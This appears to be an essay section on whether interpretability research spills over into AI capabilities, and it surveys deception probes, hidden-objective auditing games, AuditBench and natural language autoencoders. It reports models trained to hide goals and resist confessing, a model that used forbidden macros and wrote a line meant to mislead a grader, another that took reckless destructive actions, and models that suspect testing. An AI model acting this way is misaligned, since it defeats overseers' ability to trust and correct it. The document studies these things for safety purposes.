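### Deception probes

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2025) trained probes much like those that Li and colleagues had used for truthfulness. According to *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (2026), they collected activations from models they had instructed to be either honest or deceptive. They then tested the probes in scenarios such as insider trading, where the model deceived someone without being told to. Testing on spontaneous deception is important because a developer can produce any number of lies on request but has few examples of spontaneous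 ones.

A probe can also pass such a test for the wrong reason. In *Rift* (2026), a probe trained on a small model's lies about one subject, such as geography, perfectly separated lies from honest answers about science and history. But every lie came from a prompt that invited the model to play a fiction game, and every honest answer came from a short, direct question. *Rift* acknowledges that the probe may have learned to recognise the game rather than the lies.

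*One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) compared 2,000 probes and found that the design of the system prompt explained 70.6 percent of the variation in their performance, far more than the training data or the choice of layer. The best single probe beat the baseline by only 0.032 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Picking the best probe for each type of deception raised the improvement to 0.108. That figure overstates the gain, because the researchers picked the probes after seeing the results, but it still suggests that a developer needs to know which type of deception to expect.

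*Telling FIBS* (2026) includes a test on eight models trained to have hidden goals, comparing their lies about those goals with honest denials of goals they don't have. The researchers asked each model "Did you respond truthfully?" and read its activations at that point. The median probe score, on the same scale, was 0.91, no better than the 0.91 scored by the models' own answers to the question. An activation oracle, which is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations, scored 0.94. With a model that deliberately did badly at mathematics, four probe designs scored only 0.60 to 0.64.

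Even a high score may not be enough for monitoring. Suppose 20 of a model's 100,000 answers are deceptive, and a probe catches 90 percent of deceptive answers with a false alarm rate of 1 percent. It flags 18 deceptive answers and about 1,000 honest ones, and someone has to read them all.

### A model with a hidden objective

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) trained a variant of Claude Haiku 3.5 in two stages to pursue a secret goal, then asked teams to find it. The goal was to please reward models, which developers train to imitate human ratings and then use to score answers.

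1. Its training text included invented documents about a fictitious Oxford paper. According to them, all reward models share 52 preferences, such as liking recipes with chocolate and disliking advice to see a doctor.
2. Further training taught the model to act on 47 of these preferences and to conceal that it was doing so. The other five presumably served to check whether it had learned the general goal or only 47 habits.

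The resulting model had dozens of odd habits with a single cause. Four teams had to find that cause, and three succeeded. Amodei writes that some teams made good use of interpretability tools.

Each person can play this game only once, so Anthropic built AI agents to replay it. In *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, a single agent found the goal in 13 percent of attempts and often stuck to its first hypothesis. Running many agents in parallel and pooling their findings raised the rate to 42 percent. Interpretability tools and a search engine for the training data were both key to finding the goal. These rates may be too high because the researchers also used this game to develop the agents.

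The interpretability tools may have done much the same job as the search engine. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) points out that the agents succeeded with a sparse autoencoder trained on the model's own training data, including the fake documents, but failed with one trained on text that left those documents out.

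### AuditBench

Because a single planted goal is a narrow test of auditing methods, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built *AuditBench*, a set of 56 models based on Llama 3.3 70B. The models cover 14 hidden behaviours, such as a subtle preference for Russia's interests or cheating on impossible coding tests. The team produced each behaviour in four ways, pairing each of two kinds of training to implant it with each of two kinds to stop the model from confessing.

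The auditor was an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5. It could chat with the model and usually had one extra tool. After a long investigation it made ten guesses, and it succeeded if any was right.

| Extra tool | Success rate (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5 |
| Having the model continue raw text, with a helper model writing varied openings | 58.0 |
| Having the model write the user's messages, with a helper | 53.2 |
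| Writing the first words of the model's answer, with a helper | 51.6 |
| Any of these three without a helper | 34.5–35.0 |
| Steering the model towards honesty | 22.3 |

Only the last tool in the table uses activations, and it made results worse. Models steered towards honesty often confessed to misbehaviours they didn't have, and the agent followed these false leads.

Tools that read or change activations raised the agent's average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 percent on the easiest models. On models with the stronger training against confessing, the agent did 3.5 to 3.8 points worse with these tools than with no tool. Sometimes the tool found evidence that the agent didn't use. For the model that cheated on coding tests, for example, a sparse autoencoder showed features about the format of programming contests, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles.

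*AuditBench* may make auditing look easier than it is. Training a model on one narrow behaviour leaves clear traces in its activations, whereas a goal that emerged during ordinary training might not.

### Natural language autoencoders

In May 2026 Anthropic published the natural language autoencoder, a tool that describes a model's activations in ordinary sentences. It consists of two language models that both start as copies of the model under study.

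1. The verbalizer receives the activations $h$ at one token and writes a description of them.
2. The reconstructor reads only the description and tries to reproduce the activations. Call its attempt $\hat h$.
3. Reinforcement learning rewards the verbalizer for descriptions that let the reconstructor come close, while the reconstructor trains on the same descriptions.

The measure of success is

$$\text{variance explained} = 1 - \frac{\text{average of } \|h - \hat h\|^2}{\text{average of } \|h - \bar h\|^2},$$

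where $\bar h$ is the average activation. A reconstructor that always guessed the average would score 0, and a perfect one would score 1. Anthropic's versions reached 0.6 to 0.8.

This score doesn't require a description to be readable or true. To keep the text readable, the team first trained both models on summaries written by Claude. Some early runs without this step produced garbled text even as their scores rose. The descriptions still contain invented details, so the researchers trust recurring themes more than single claims. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* also acknowledges that the verbalizer could infer things that the activations don't contain. A blog post, *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, concludes from this that the method doesn't give real understanding and might invent the thoughts that a safety team is looking for.

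Some evidence suggests that the descriptions are more than guesses. When Claude Opus 4.6 was about to finish a couplet with "rabbit", the team changed the description to one about a mouse, turned both versions back into activations, and steered the model with the difference between them. The model replaced the rabbit, usually with a mouse or a house, in about half of the attempts.

Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that agents with the new tool also did better in the hidden-objective game. Without seeing the training data, they found the goal in 12 to 15 percent of attempts, compared with less than 3 percent for agents with other interpretability tools. The result depends on the layer, because a version trained on a later layer revealed particular habits but never the goal behind them.

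### Internal methods in system cards

A system card is the report a developer publishes with a model about its abilities and safety tests. In its alignment assessment for the Opus 4.6 card, Anthropic experimented with activation oracles, attribution graphs and sparse autoencoder features. It also used autoencoder features for the Claude Mythos Preview card, and *White-Box Interpretability*, a summary of the methods, lists examples such as "strategic manipulation" and "avoiding suspicion". In the card for Mythos 5 and Fable 5, Anthropic reports that Mythos 5 sometimes takes reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goals, and that the model's internals indicate it is aware of transgressing, which behaviour alone could not show.

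Anthropic has also looked for signs that a model suspects it is being tested but doesn't say so. The autoencoder's descriptions showed such signs in 16 percent of cases in a test of destructive coding, 26 percent of problems on the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified, and under 1 percent of real conversations with Claude. These percentages are useful for comparing tests, but they don't measure how strong the model's suspicion is.

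Anthropic has also tested its whole audit. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) report that a person working with an auditing agent identified three models trained to sabotage the company and didn't flag two harmless ones. The three models hadn't been trained to conceal this, so the test was easier than the hidden-objective game.

### Why little should spill over

An audit produces a finding about one model. If a developer learns that her model is hiding a goal, she has a reason to delay its release or retrain it, but she hasn't learned how to make it write better code. The behaviours that researchers plant in models to test audits, such as adding chocolate to every recipe, aren't useful to her either.

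Deception probes are also hard to reuse. A probe that works for one kind of lie may miss another, and the best system prompt varies too. *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* reports that the directions that detect deception can differ from those that control it. A good detector may therefore be a poor tool for changing behaviour, as AxBench found for linear probes in general.

Similarly, Hobbhahn and Chan judged in *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research?* that detection methods such as probing carry less risk than foundational insights, because such methods seldom have major implications for how people design or train networks. Nothing in the later work on deception probes contradicts this. The most successful tools in *AuditBench* didn't use activations and required only a helper model that writes a variety of prompts.

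*AuditBench* includes a recipe for training models not to confess. Somebody could misuse it to hide a harmful behaviour, but that would not be spillover.

### A bug in the training data

The case for low spillover is weaker for general-purpose tools. Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in another language. In one case, the user's message mentioned vodka and the model replied in Russian. The autoencoder's descriptions referred to Russian well before the word "vodka", and the model still answered in Russian when the researchers changed the drink to champagne. In five such conversations, each with a different language, the descriptions named the language long before the model used it.

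Fraser-Taliente and colleagues guessed that the training data contained foreign-language exchanges in which somebody had translated the question into English but not the answer. The model would then have learned to look for hints of the user's "real" language. They searched the data and found such examples. A developer who finds them can remove them, which makes the model more reliable for everyone who writes in English.

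This is the best public example of the debugging route that Hobbhahn and Chan described, and it involves a commercial model. It is less certain that the tool made the difference, because an engineer who had noticed the Russian replies might have searched the data for English questions with foreign-language answers anyway. The example is also only partly spillover, because Anthropic presents the tool as a way to improve reliability as well as safety.

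The amount of compute the verbalizer needs limits this spillover for now. It writes hundreds of tokens for each set of activations it describes, so Anthropic considers it impractical for monitoring a model at large scale during training. Sparse autoencoders take less compute to run, and researchers outside safety have already used them to tune reasoning models in controlled tests.

### Detectors as training targets

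Hobbhahn and Chan also worried about what they called "leaking the alignment test set". If researchers publish a good deception detector, companies may train their models until the detector stops flagging them. The models might then avoid the kinds of deception the researchers had thought of and still deceive people in other ways.

Companies have a motive to train models with lie-detecting probes, because the probes could provide a cheap reward, as Goodfire's did for made-up claims. If the model became more accurate instead of learning to evade the probe, that would be spillover. In 2023, Neel Nanda expected that using interpretability in training with human feedback would improve both capabilities and safety. He still wanted people to test it, partly to see whether it would just break the interpretability methods and make failures more subtle.

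No company has publicly said that it trained a model against a deception detector, so this leak is still hypothetical. The nearest evidence is indirect. Sheshadri and colleagues trained models not to confess, using only the text of their answers, and tools that read activations also became less useful. In a training exercise for Mythos Preview, the instructions prohibited macros, a kind of coding shortcut. The model used one anyway and added a line to its script declaring that it hadn't. The autoencoder's descriptions suggested the line was meant to mislead a grader. If a model can learn to mislead a grader that reads its code, it may also learn to mislead one that reads its activations.

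Hobbhahn and Chan's answer was to keep some tests in reserve. But fewer people check those tests, so a flaw like the fiction game in *Rift* could go unnoticed for longer.

### Awareness of being tested

Research on how models recognise tests could help someone make models better at recognising them. Anthropic has documented part of this risk using steering vectors, which its researchers made by comparing a prompt that says the model is being tested with a matched prompt that doesn't. Adding the vectors to Opus 4.6 increased signs of test awareness in all six evaluations the researchers tried, and subtracting them reduced those signs.

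Anthropic subtracts the vectors to see how a model behaves when it is less likely to suspect a test. A developer who added them might get a model that behaves better in tests, which would make it look safer without making it more capable.

This research would make agents more capable if it helped them understand their situation. For example, an agent that can tell a practice server from a live one is less likely to delete a customer's files. But nobody has shown that the research helps a model tell the two apart. The vectors only raise or lower the model's suspicion, and they don't make it more accurate.

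### Reliability as a selling point

The ability to detect deception and hidden goals has some commercial value. Amodei writes that companies avoid using AI in some financial and safety-critical work because they can't put limits on its mistakes, and that the law rules out unexplainable decisions in areas such as mortgage lending. He says Anthropic will try to turn interpretability into a commercial advantage, and he encourages competitors who don't want that to happen to invest in it too.

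This is a statement of intent, and a model that customers trust more isn't necessarily more capable. Greater trust could still speed up AI development indirectly by increasing a company's revenue, which can pay for larger training runs. But research on deception probably wouldn't earn much of that revenue. A bank that refuses a mortgage, for example, has to give its reasons, and an audit showing that the model has no hidden goal doesn't supply them.

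## Does the aim of the research predict how much spills over?

The aim of interpretability research only weakly predicts how much it spills over into capabilities. One finding about how networks work in general has been used more in products than any finding from a safety project, but safety projects have also raised test scores and saved compute. So far, a better predictor is whether a finding bears on something that developers of large models already spend heavily on.

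### Baker's hypothesis

The idea that a project's aim matters comes from the 2023 argument about H3. In the comments on the forum post *Interpretability Externalities Case Study*, Garrett Baker wrote that interpretability seemed harmful overall, but that some kinds were much better than others.

Baker compared two research groups. Anthropic's circuits researchers had tried to understand the transformer and its training in general, and every paper he knew of that used interpretability to improve capabilities seemed to rely on their work. The other group worked on shard theory, an account of how a learning system acquires its values, and had tried to understand only values. This group had produced activation additions, steering vectors each made from a pair of contrasting prompts. Baker knew of no other new safety method from interpretability.

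His explanation was that capability gains are easier to find than safety gains, and more people look for them. A commenter on *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research?* made the same assumption and added that the incentives favour capabilities too. If a general project produced 20 findings, each with a 10 percent chance of leading to a more capable model and a 1 percent chance of leading to a safer one, it would yield two capability gains and 0.2 safety gains on average. A project on models' values might produce only five findings, each with a 2 percent chance of a capability gain and a 5 percent chance of a safety gain. It would do better on both counts, with an average of 0.1 capability gains and 0.25 safety gains. These numbers are invented, and nobody has measured the real ones.

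Baker also expected that solving superposition would do more harm than good, unless very powerful AI was so close that the short-term benefits for safety mattered more. Superposition is the way a network stores more features than it has numbers in a layer by letting them overlap. He also worried about research that locates optimisation algorithms operating inside networks. He wanted researchers to choose topics where they could predict that any eventual use would be for safety, without giving up theory or ambition.

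One commenter replied that he had judged the general work by the wrong standard. Researchers who want a thorough understanding of networks aren't trying to fix a particular problem in today's models, the commenter argued, so it is no surprise that they have produced few safety methods. Baker asked how anyone could make AI safe without working on concrete problems at some point. Another commenter agreed that targeted projects may solve their chosen problems faster and more cheaply, but thought general understanding was more likely to help with problems that nobody knew to target.

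Anthropic's natural language autoencoder, which describes a model's activations in ordinary sentences, is a small example of that last point. When a Claude model answered English questions in Russian, the tool pointed to the faulty training data responsible, though it wasn't built for that purpose. The example also supports Baker's case, since the unexpected problem was one of reliability.

### Hobbhahn and Chan's ranking

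In *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research?*, Hobbhahn and Chan ranked the risk of research by the kind of result it produces, not by its aim. They considered foundational insights the riskiest, because these can lead to major changes in architectures or training. They thought detection methods such as probing were less risky, and that a project adding evidence for an earlier finding, such as one more circuit, carried very little risk.

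The ranking concerns how large the effect could be. Hobbhahn and Chan thought that a few findings would account for most of the impact, both good and bad, so a researcher who has published five minor results without harm can't conclude that a major one will be harmless. Their example was also superposition, where a breakthrough might make models far easier to read but might also lead to transformers that need a tenth of the compute. They thought the risk would depend on the form of the solution, since a method that only rewrites activations as sparse features seemed less likely to advance capabilities than an insight into how transformers represent features everywhere.

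The bottom of the ranking has held up fairly well. Finding the circuits that GPT-2 uses to pick the right name or a later year has changed no architecture. But the discovery of retrieval heads, in a search partly inspired by induction heads, looks like a case of finding one more circuit, and it led to *DuoAttention*'s smaller cache. Probes have also become more useful to developers than the ranking suggests, because Goodfire used them in training as rewards that take little compute.

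The finding that spilled over furthest, that models take several layers to work out what a name refers to, doesn't fit any of the categories. Few people would call it a foundational insight, but DeepSeek's engineers cited it as a reason for Engram. Foundational research on grokking, by contrast, has had no visible effect on large models. A ranking of research by its potential to spill over could still be right, because a risky finding can come to nothing, but these cases make the ranking hard to check.

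### One tech tree

A more radical objection to Baker is that nobody can separate safety findings from capability findings in advance. A commenter on *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research?* wrote that "it's all one tech tree", referring to the charts in strategy games that show which technologies unlock others. On this view, understanding a network better helps people align it and make it more capable about equally. The commenter gave the example of quantum mechanics, which doesn't divide into a branch for bombs and a branch for reactors.

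The commenter gave the example of a tool that let engineers understand AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, so completely that they could write its algorithm by hand and discard the network. The commenter thought that serious progress on alignment needs about this level of understanding, and expected it to bring large capability gains too. Some insights might help one goal slightly more than the other, but researchers would probably learn which ones only years after publication.

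*Some background for reasoning about dual-use alignment research* (2023) describes research as a game in which players with different motives unlock technologies. The safety-minded players hope to reach a safe form of very powerful AI before anyone reaches a dangerous one. Whether a finding helps them depends on what it unlocks and what the other players do, so the same finding could be good in one situation and bad in another. The post concludes that there are few general rules and that predictions have to be made topic by topic.

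The post also gives two reasons why a safety aim offers limited protection against spillover. First, getting a model to do what people want is valuable to any company, which is why reinforcement learning from human feedback spread so quickly. Second, safety plans often need general-purpose techniques. A researcher may study how to make a model cope with unusual inputs because her safety plan depends on it, but other engineers want the same ability for ordinary products.

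A safety researcher may add noticeably to such ingredients even though many other people already work on them. The post estimates that ICML 2022, a leading machine-learning conference, had about 50 papers on robustness in deep learning, so one good paper adds around 2 percent. It also guesses that only about ten people's worth of work bears on the kind of robustness that very powerful AI would need, which safety researchers are more likely to choose. One researcher's share of that work would be larger, though the figure of ten is little more than a hunch.

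The tech-tree argument seems right about powerful general tools and wrong about many narrow results, such as what an audit finds in a single model. But it is mostly about understanding good enough to make AI safe, which nobody has yet, so we can't test it against existing cases.

*Dual-Useness is a Ratio* also argues against sorting research into safe and unsafe kinds. It says that most safety techniques slightly speed up AI and slightly improve the chance of a good outcome, and it recommends comparing the two effects. Baker's hypothesis could therefore be wrong about spillover and still give good advice, if work on models' values helps safety more for the same amount of spillover. The cases here are evidence only about spillover.

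### The cases side by side

The table gives the strongest result for each kind of research, using the four levels of evidence. Some rows include gains that the researchers intended, which aren't spillover but are useful for comparing aims.

| Research | Main aim | Where the gains landed | Strongest evidence | How directly they followed | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circuits, and how models process names | explain networks | architecture | adopted (Engram) | indirectly, through a newly designed module | tables of phrases are much older |
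| Scaling laws and hyperparameter transfer | improve training | training | adopted, and Chinchilla probably made a difference | directly, as settings to use | most of it isn't interpretability |
| Grokking and singular learning theory | explain learning | none at scale | cited as inspiration | very indirectly | the citation may be a courtesy |
| Attention scores in unstable runs | stabilise training | training | adopted (Kimi K2, Gemma 3) | directly, in a few lines of code | several teams saw the problem at once |
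| Attention sinks and retrieval heads | cheaper inference, some explanation | inference and architecture | adopted (StreamingLLM, gated attention) | directly for sinks, through a new test for retrieval heads | other methods save as much |
| Probes and steering vectors | safety and control | inference and training | controlled test | directly | prompting often works as well |
| How reasoning models think | explanation, monitoring, shorter chains | inference | controlled test | directly | simpler stopping methods often do better |
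| Causes of mistakes | explain errors | training | controlled test in small models | directly, for one task at a time | ordinary fixes are easier |
| Deception and hidden goals | safety | training data | credited by the developer for one repair | through a general-purpose tool | engineers might have found the fault anyway |

About seven cases in these rows are reasonably clear examples of spillover. Four came from research on networks in general. Induction heads contributed to H3 and Hyena, and the finding about names contributed to Engram. Retrieval heads contributed to *DuoAttention*, and experiments that swap activations between runs contributed to ReFT, an efficient way to adapt a trained model. The other three came from research on safety. Steering LLaMA towards truthfulness also raised its general knowledge score, probes that detected when a model had internally reached an answer saved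 tokens, and the autoencoder exposed the faulty training data.

Of the seven cases, only Engram has become part of a widely used model. It belongs to the general group, as Baker would expect, but even if aim made no difference, a single adopted case would fall in that group four times out of seven. His hypothesis could also be wrong about the rate of spillover per project even if the counts favoured it. Nobody has counted the projects, but if researchers had run ten general projects for every safety project, four general cases and three safety cases would mean that safety projects spilled over more than seven times as often.

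### Cases that don't fit

Research on grokking is the clearest example of general research with little spillover. The only recorded sign that it influenced new architectures is an acknowledgment. *Interpretability Externalities Case Study* points out that Hyena's designers said their work wouldn't have been possible without research on the mechanisms of transformers, and cited two papers on grokking along with the induction-heads paper. But nothing in Hyena's design obviously depends on how a network learns clock arithmetic.

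Sparse autoencoders are a more surprising example, because for several years they were the main attempt to deal with superposition. Astral Codex Ten's *The Story So Far*, a blogger's guide to the field, describes how features that had looked precise turned out to be vague. One that researchers had taken to mean "God" might respond to any awe-inspiring text, or to text with no logical connection to religion. In practical work such as lie detection, the features generally did no better than simpler methods. Baker's prediction about superposition is still untested, though, because autoencoders are only a partial solution, and of the sparse kind that Hobbhahn and Chan thought less likely to advance capabilities.

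Inference-Time Intervention, the method that steered LLaMA towards truthfulness, counts against Baker in another way. A commenter on his hypothesis, citing private correspondence, said the method grew out of the same researchers' work on Othello-GPT, a small network trained to predict moves in the board game Othello. The researchers had studied the network to learn whether it keeps track of the board. Research on a general question thus led to a safety method, which in turn raised scores on general knowledge. Another commenter suggested that methods for editing single facts in a model also began with general research. Baker's list of safety methods from interpretability was therefore too short, and a project's aim is a poor guide to how others will use its results.

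His two categories also leave out the research with the largest effects, which was meant to improve models. A commenter on *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research?* argued that people who aren't trying to get more out of training probably won't, because it is hard and many others are already trying. Someone replied that the physicists who studied nuclear fission weren't working on weapons. So far the first commenter has mostly been right. Chinchilla, hyperparameter transfer, normalised attention and StreamingLLM all came from teams that wanted better or cheaper models. The fission example does apply to Engram, but Engram also needed a team of engineers who were looking for an improvement.

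### Other predictors

A finding might spread because it is close to the training loop, the cycle of running a model, measuring it and adjusting it. *Deconfusing “Capabilities vs. Alignment”* suggests that most interpretability tools don't help with small improvements to existing designs, because engineers can try a change faster than they can analyse a network. It also records an objection that tools for visualising training shorten the cycle. Kimi K2's developers, who clipped attention scores during training, benefited from this kind of measurement. Another commenter guessed in 2023 that interpretability would help developers with details of gradient flow or running models in lower precision. The work on attention scores and on massive activations came close to both.

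Closeness to training explains why that work spread quickly. It doesn't explain StreamingLLM, which requires no training, or singular learning theory, which describes training but has changed nothing in large models. Judging by closeness also gives a different answer from Baker's about some current projects. Goodfire's *Intentional design* describes a plan to use interpretability to guide new models towards sharing human values, which is the sort of aim Baker recommended. But the work takes place during training, where Goodfire's probes have already served as rewards that take little compute. If other companies use such rewards to train models for coding or research, closeness to training will have predicted the spillover better than aim did.

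Whether a result reduces a large expense is a better guide to its adoption than the aim of the research. Developers have adopted six of the results in widely used models or software: Chinchilla's ratio, hyperparameter transfer, normalised or clipped attention, StreamingLLM, gated attention and Engram. Each reduces a large expense, such as tuning a model, restarting a failed run, storing the cache or using layers to look up names. Another four address a large expense, but there is no clear evidence that developers have adopted them: H3, *DuoAttention*, probes that stop reasoning early and probes as rewards. Grokking, GPT-2's circuits, the repair of long multiplication and deception probes don't reduce any large expense, and developers have adopted none of them to improve their models.

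This is partly circular, since companies adopt things that save money, but an engineer can often estimate the expense beforehand. She could calculate how much memory a long text uses in the key-value cache without knowing anything about attention sinks. She could also see that fixing a model's multiplication errors costs little when the model can call a calculator. The expense is less useful for predicting whether a finding will work, as H3 and the reasoning probes show, because a large expense attracts many competing solutions.

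A metric can also help, because engineers can try many variations and keep whatever scores best, but it has to track something that developers already want. Fu and colleagues could test H3 on two artificial tasks in minutes. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* argues that researchers should commit either to understanding the machine or to moving a metric, but choosing a metric doesn't guarantee spillover. *AxBench* provided one for steering, and the methods that beat prompting on it usually made models worse at other things. Success rates in the hidden-objective game measure how well auditors do, so raising them doesn't make any model more capable. TruthfulQA does track something developers want, which may be why steering on it also raised general knowledge.

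The Bitter Lesson, which Chan cited, suggests that a finding will last if it works at scale without added structure. This fits Chinchilla and hyperparameter transfer, which add no structure, and so far it fits H3. Normalised attention resembles layer normalisation, one of the known exceptions. Engram is harder to reconcile with this view, because it adds a lookup table for phrases and still survived scaling to a large released model. Researchers can check whether a finding works at scale only by training larger models, so this condition is less useful than cost for judging a project at the start.

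Cost therefore fits the record best, and closeness to training helps explain how fast a finding spreads. Both conclusions rest on ten results that touch a large expense and a handful that don't, and on judgements made after the outcomes were known. A commenter on *A rocket interpretability analogy* gives two more reasons for caution. The first is that a paper introducing a technique shouldn't be the main evidence that the technique is good, and much of the table relies on such papers. The second is that before a technique has strong results, a company's decision to invest in it depends heavily on chance, such as what appeals to its research leaders and whether a capable engineer is free. With only six adoptions, two or three such accidents could change which predictor looks best.

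## How can a researcher choose projects with little spillover?

A researcher can reduce spillover by picking projects that address a specific safety problem, dropping those whose main use would be to make models cheaper or more capable, and showing results to a few people first when unsure about publishing them. Nobody has tested how well these rules work, and several of the people who proposed them also worry about too much caution.

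### Choosing what to work on

In *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research?*, Neel Nanda argued that the choice of project matters more than the decision to publish. If publishing a result would do harm, the researcher should probably have worked on something with a clearer benefit. He also thought that a small, fast-growing field was the best place to set norms about good research.

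Nanda suggested asking whether a result would directly help someone who works on capabilities without adding to anyone's understanding of models. Few interpretability projects would fail this test. A trick for shrinking the key-value cache would fail if nobody learned anything about attention from it. The discovery of induction heads would pass because it taught researchers a great deal, even though Nanda mentions it as the kind of effect that concerns him. He chose not to be stricter because he thought that trying to foresee what other people might build on a fundamental insight was too hard and too paralysing to be worthwhile.

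Stephen Casper advised that if work is too risky to publish, it is often better not to do it at all, because secrecy doesn't stop people from misusing or copying it. He allowed for exceptions, such as helping a careful developer stay competitive, but wanted the people who do risky work to have no financial stake in it. That condition would rule out many interpretability researchers at AI companies, whose pay often includes shares.

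Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022), in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, advise researchers to measure spillover. A researcher should test how much her method improves a safety score, and then whether anyone could use it to raise general capabilities, such as accuracy on ImageNet photographs. Their example is anomaly detection, or noticing inputs that differ from the training data. More accurate image classifiers tend to be better at detecting anomalies anyway, so a method deserves credit only for improvement beyond that trend.

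Suppose that, among ordinary models, each extra point of accuracy comes with half a point of anomaly detection. If a method raises detection by $\Delta S$ points and accuracy by $\Delta C$, its contribution beyond the trend is

$$\Delta S - 0.5\,\Delta C.$$

If each point of accuracy normally brings half a point of detection, a method that adds 6 points of detection and 2 of accuracy contributes 5 points of detection of its own. A method that adds 4 points of detection and 8 of accuracy contributes none, because the accuracy gain alone would have brought those 4 points. Hendrycks and Mazeika suggest that more cautious researchers also try to keep the gain in general capability close to zero.

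They apply the same reasoning to the choice of goal. Making a model more truthful can mean making it more accurate, better calibrated or more honest. They recommend working on calibration and honesty, because greater accuracy is a gain in general capability. They also warn against training models on people's preferences about everyday tasks, because users prefer smarter models.

This advice suits projects that produce a method rather than an explanation. An explanation doesn't change a model's score, so a researcher who followed the advice while studying induction heads in 2022 would have had nothing to report.

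Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025) starts from the safety benefit instead. The company's interpretability team, which Nanda leads, had been trying to reverse-engineer networks completely but was disappointed with its progress. The team spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders and now thinks it would have learned much faster by testing them on practical tasks. It recommends the following procedure for a focused project.

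1. Choose a stepping stone towards safe advanced AI, such as stopping models from behaving differently when they suspect a test. The team calls this a North Star.
2. Find a proxy task, something measurable on a current model that would show progress towards the North Star.
3. Try the simplest methods first, such as prompting, steering and reading the chain of thought.
4. Develop a new method only if the simple ones fail.

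A researcher who prefers to follow her curiosity should set a time limit, ideally about two weeks, and then look for a task that confirms what she has learned. If she can't find one, she should usually move on.

The team's main example is an audit of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model had stopped misbehaving in Anthropic's existing tests, partly because it had become good at recognising tests. When Anthropic's researchers subtracted a steering vector for test awareness, the rate of misbehaviour rose to about 8 percent. They had made the vector from a single pair of contrasting prompts and understood little of what else was happening in the model.

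Starting from a safety task should reduce spillover, because it excludes projects with no safety use. But no step in the procedure checks whether a result would also make models more capable, and some of the team's advice may make that more likely. The team recommends studying current reasoning models and wants a stronger justification for work on toy models or GPT-2, whereas Nanda's example of harmless research in 2023 was his work on grokking in a toy model. The team also gives Venhoff's hybrid of a base model and a reasoning model as an example of a good project. That project's finding about what reinforcement learning teaches would obviously interest anyone who trains reasoning models.

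*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* raises a different objection, that this approach makes researchers who work with a model's internals compete with methods that take less effort. The projects that survive are then those that beat the simpler methods on some score, regardless of what they taught anyone about models. Nanda had been wary of chasing scores in 2023. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) favours measures that track a safety goal. These are less likely than general benchmarks to reward capability gains, though a truthfulness score would reward them too.

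### Releasing results in stages

Hobbhahn and Chan recommend sharing riskier research with fewer people. They describe four stages of sharing, each with more readers than the one before.

1. The researcher sends a private document to a few people who would benefit from it and whom she trusts to keep it confidential.
2. She posts the work on LessWrong or the related Alignment Forum, where a larger share of readers care about safety than at any other public venue.
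3. She puts a paper on a public preprint server, which is the least that most academics will recognise as research.
4. She submits it to a conference, where the readership is probably the largest and most varied.

A researcher can always move to the next stage but can't go back, because somebody will have saved a copy or will remember the idea. Hobbhahn and Chan also argue that most of a project's direct safety benefit comes from a fairly small group of people working on similar problems. The early stages reach many of these people, while the later ones mostly bring in recruits, citations and credibility.

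In practice, the stages of sharing a result overlap. For example, Nanda's work on grokking spread widely among academics after a Twitter thread about it went viral. The private stage also favours people with connections, since the trusted circle usually leaves out newcomers. Hobbhahn and Chan give no rule for when a result should leave the private stage. If Anthropic had first shown its work on induction heads to a dozen colleagues, they would probably have admired it, and it's hard to see what reason they would have had to wait before sharing it more widely.

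### A closed community

In *If interpretability research goes well, it may get dangerous*, Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, proposes an arrangement more permanent than a private document. People from different organisations would form a network and promise not to use what they learn to advance the most capable models. They would share everything with one another but keep the results that matter for capabilities from everyone else.

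Soares supports interpretability research and doesn't think all of it should be secret. He guesses that the field is not yet close to insights that would significantly improve AI, and that secrecy would slow its growth, which he considers important. But he expects that if the field gets far enough to make a real difference to safety, it will first come across serious capability gains and have to go private. He thinks stopping companies from publishing direct capability research is much more urgent.

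One reader of his post argued that the danger may grow, because trial and error gets more expensive as models get larger, which may lead engineers to look to interpretability for ideas.

Nobody has explained in detail how such a network would admit people or enforce its promises. A contributor to *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research?* suggested confidentiality agreements, at first based only on honour, and wanted researchers to set them up early because doing it later could take valuable time. When a commenter asked how a trusted group could share results outside a single organisation, the person who had proposed such sharing could suggest nothing better than keeping results inside one research group. He wondered about a forum where authors choose their readers, but couldn't picture it working.

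Limiting spillover is harder inside AI companies. Much of the best-known interpretability research comes from Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which also build some of the most capable models. If their interpretability teams stopped publishing, outsiders would lose access to the results, but colleagues who train the models could still ask about them. Commenters disagreed about how much pressure Anthropic's team is under to help those colleagues. One thought the team had nearly full autonomy. Another expected a subtler pressure, because people like to do work that excites the people around them.

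Secrecy also slows research. Strangers criticize published work, and people check their work more carefully when they know strangers will read it. A reader of Soares's post argued that publication matters most for tools, because they improve through use. Cars, guns and the software libraries for training networks improved because thousands of people used them, complained and made small changes. He preferred a world where capabilities were six months further ahead but everyone could easily look inside their models.

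The people who agree to keep quiet or slow down may be the ones who take the risks seriously. For that reason, another reader expected the fastest progress to come from teams that assume safety will be solved without special effort.

### A checklist

These proposals, and the finding that developers mostly adopt results that reduce a large expense, suggest five questions to ask before starting a project.

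1. Which safety problem would the result help with, and what test on a current model would show that it had helped?
2. Would the result directly help someone who wants better or cheaper models? In particular, does it bear on a large expense, such as the memory for long texts or failed training runs?
3. If the project produces a method, how much could it raise general capabilities, including in the hands of a developer who wants it to?
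4. Would a narrower project give most of the safety benefit with less spillover?
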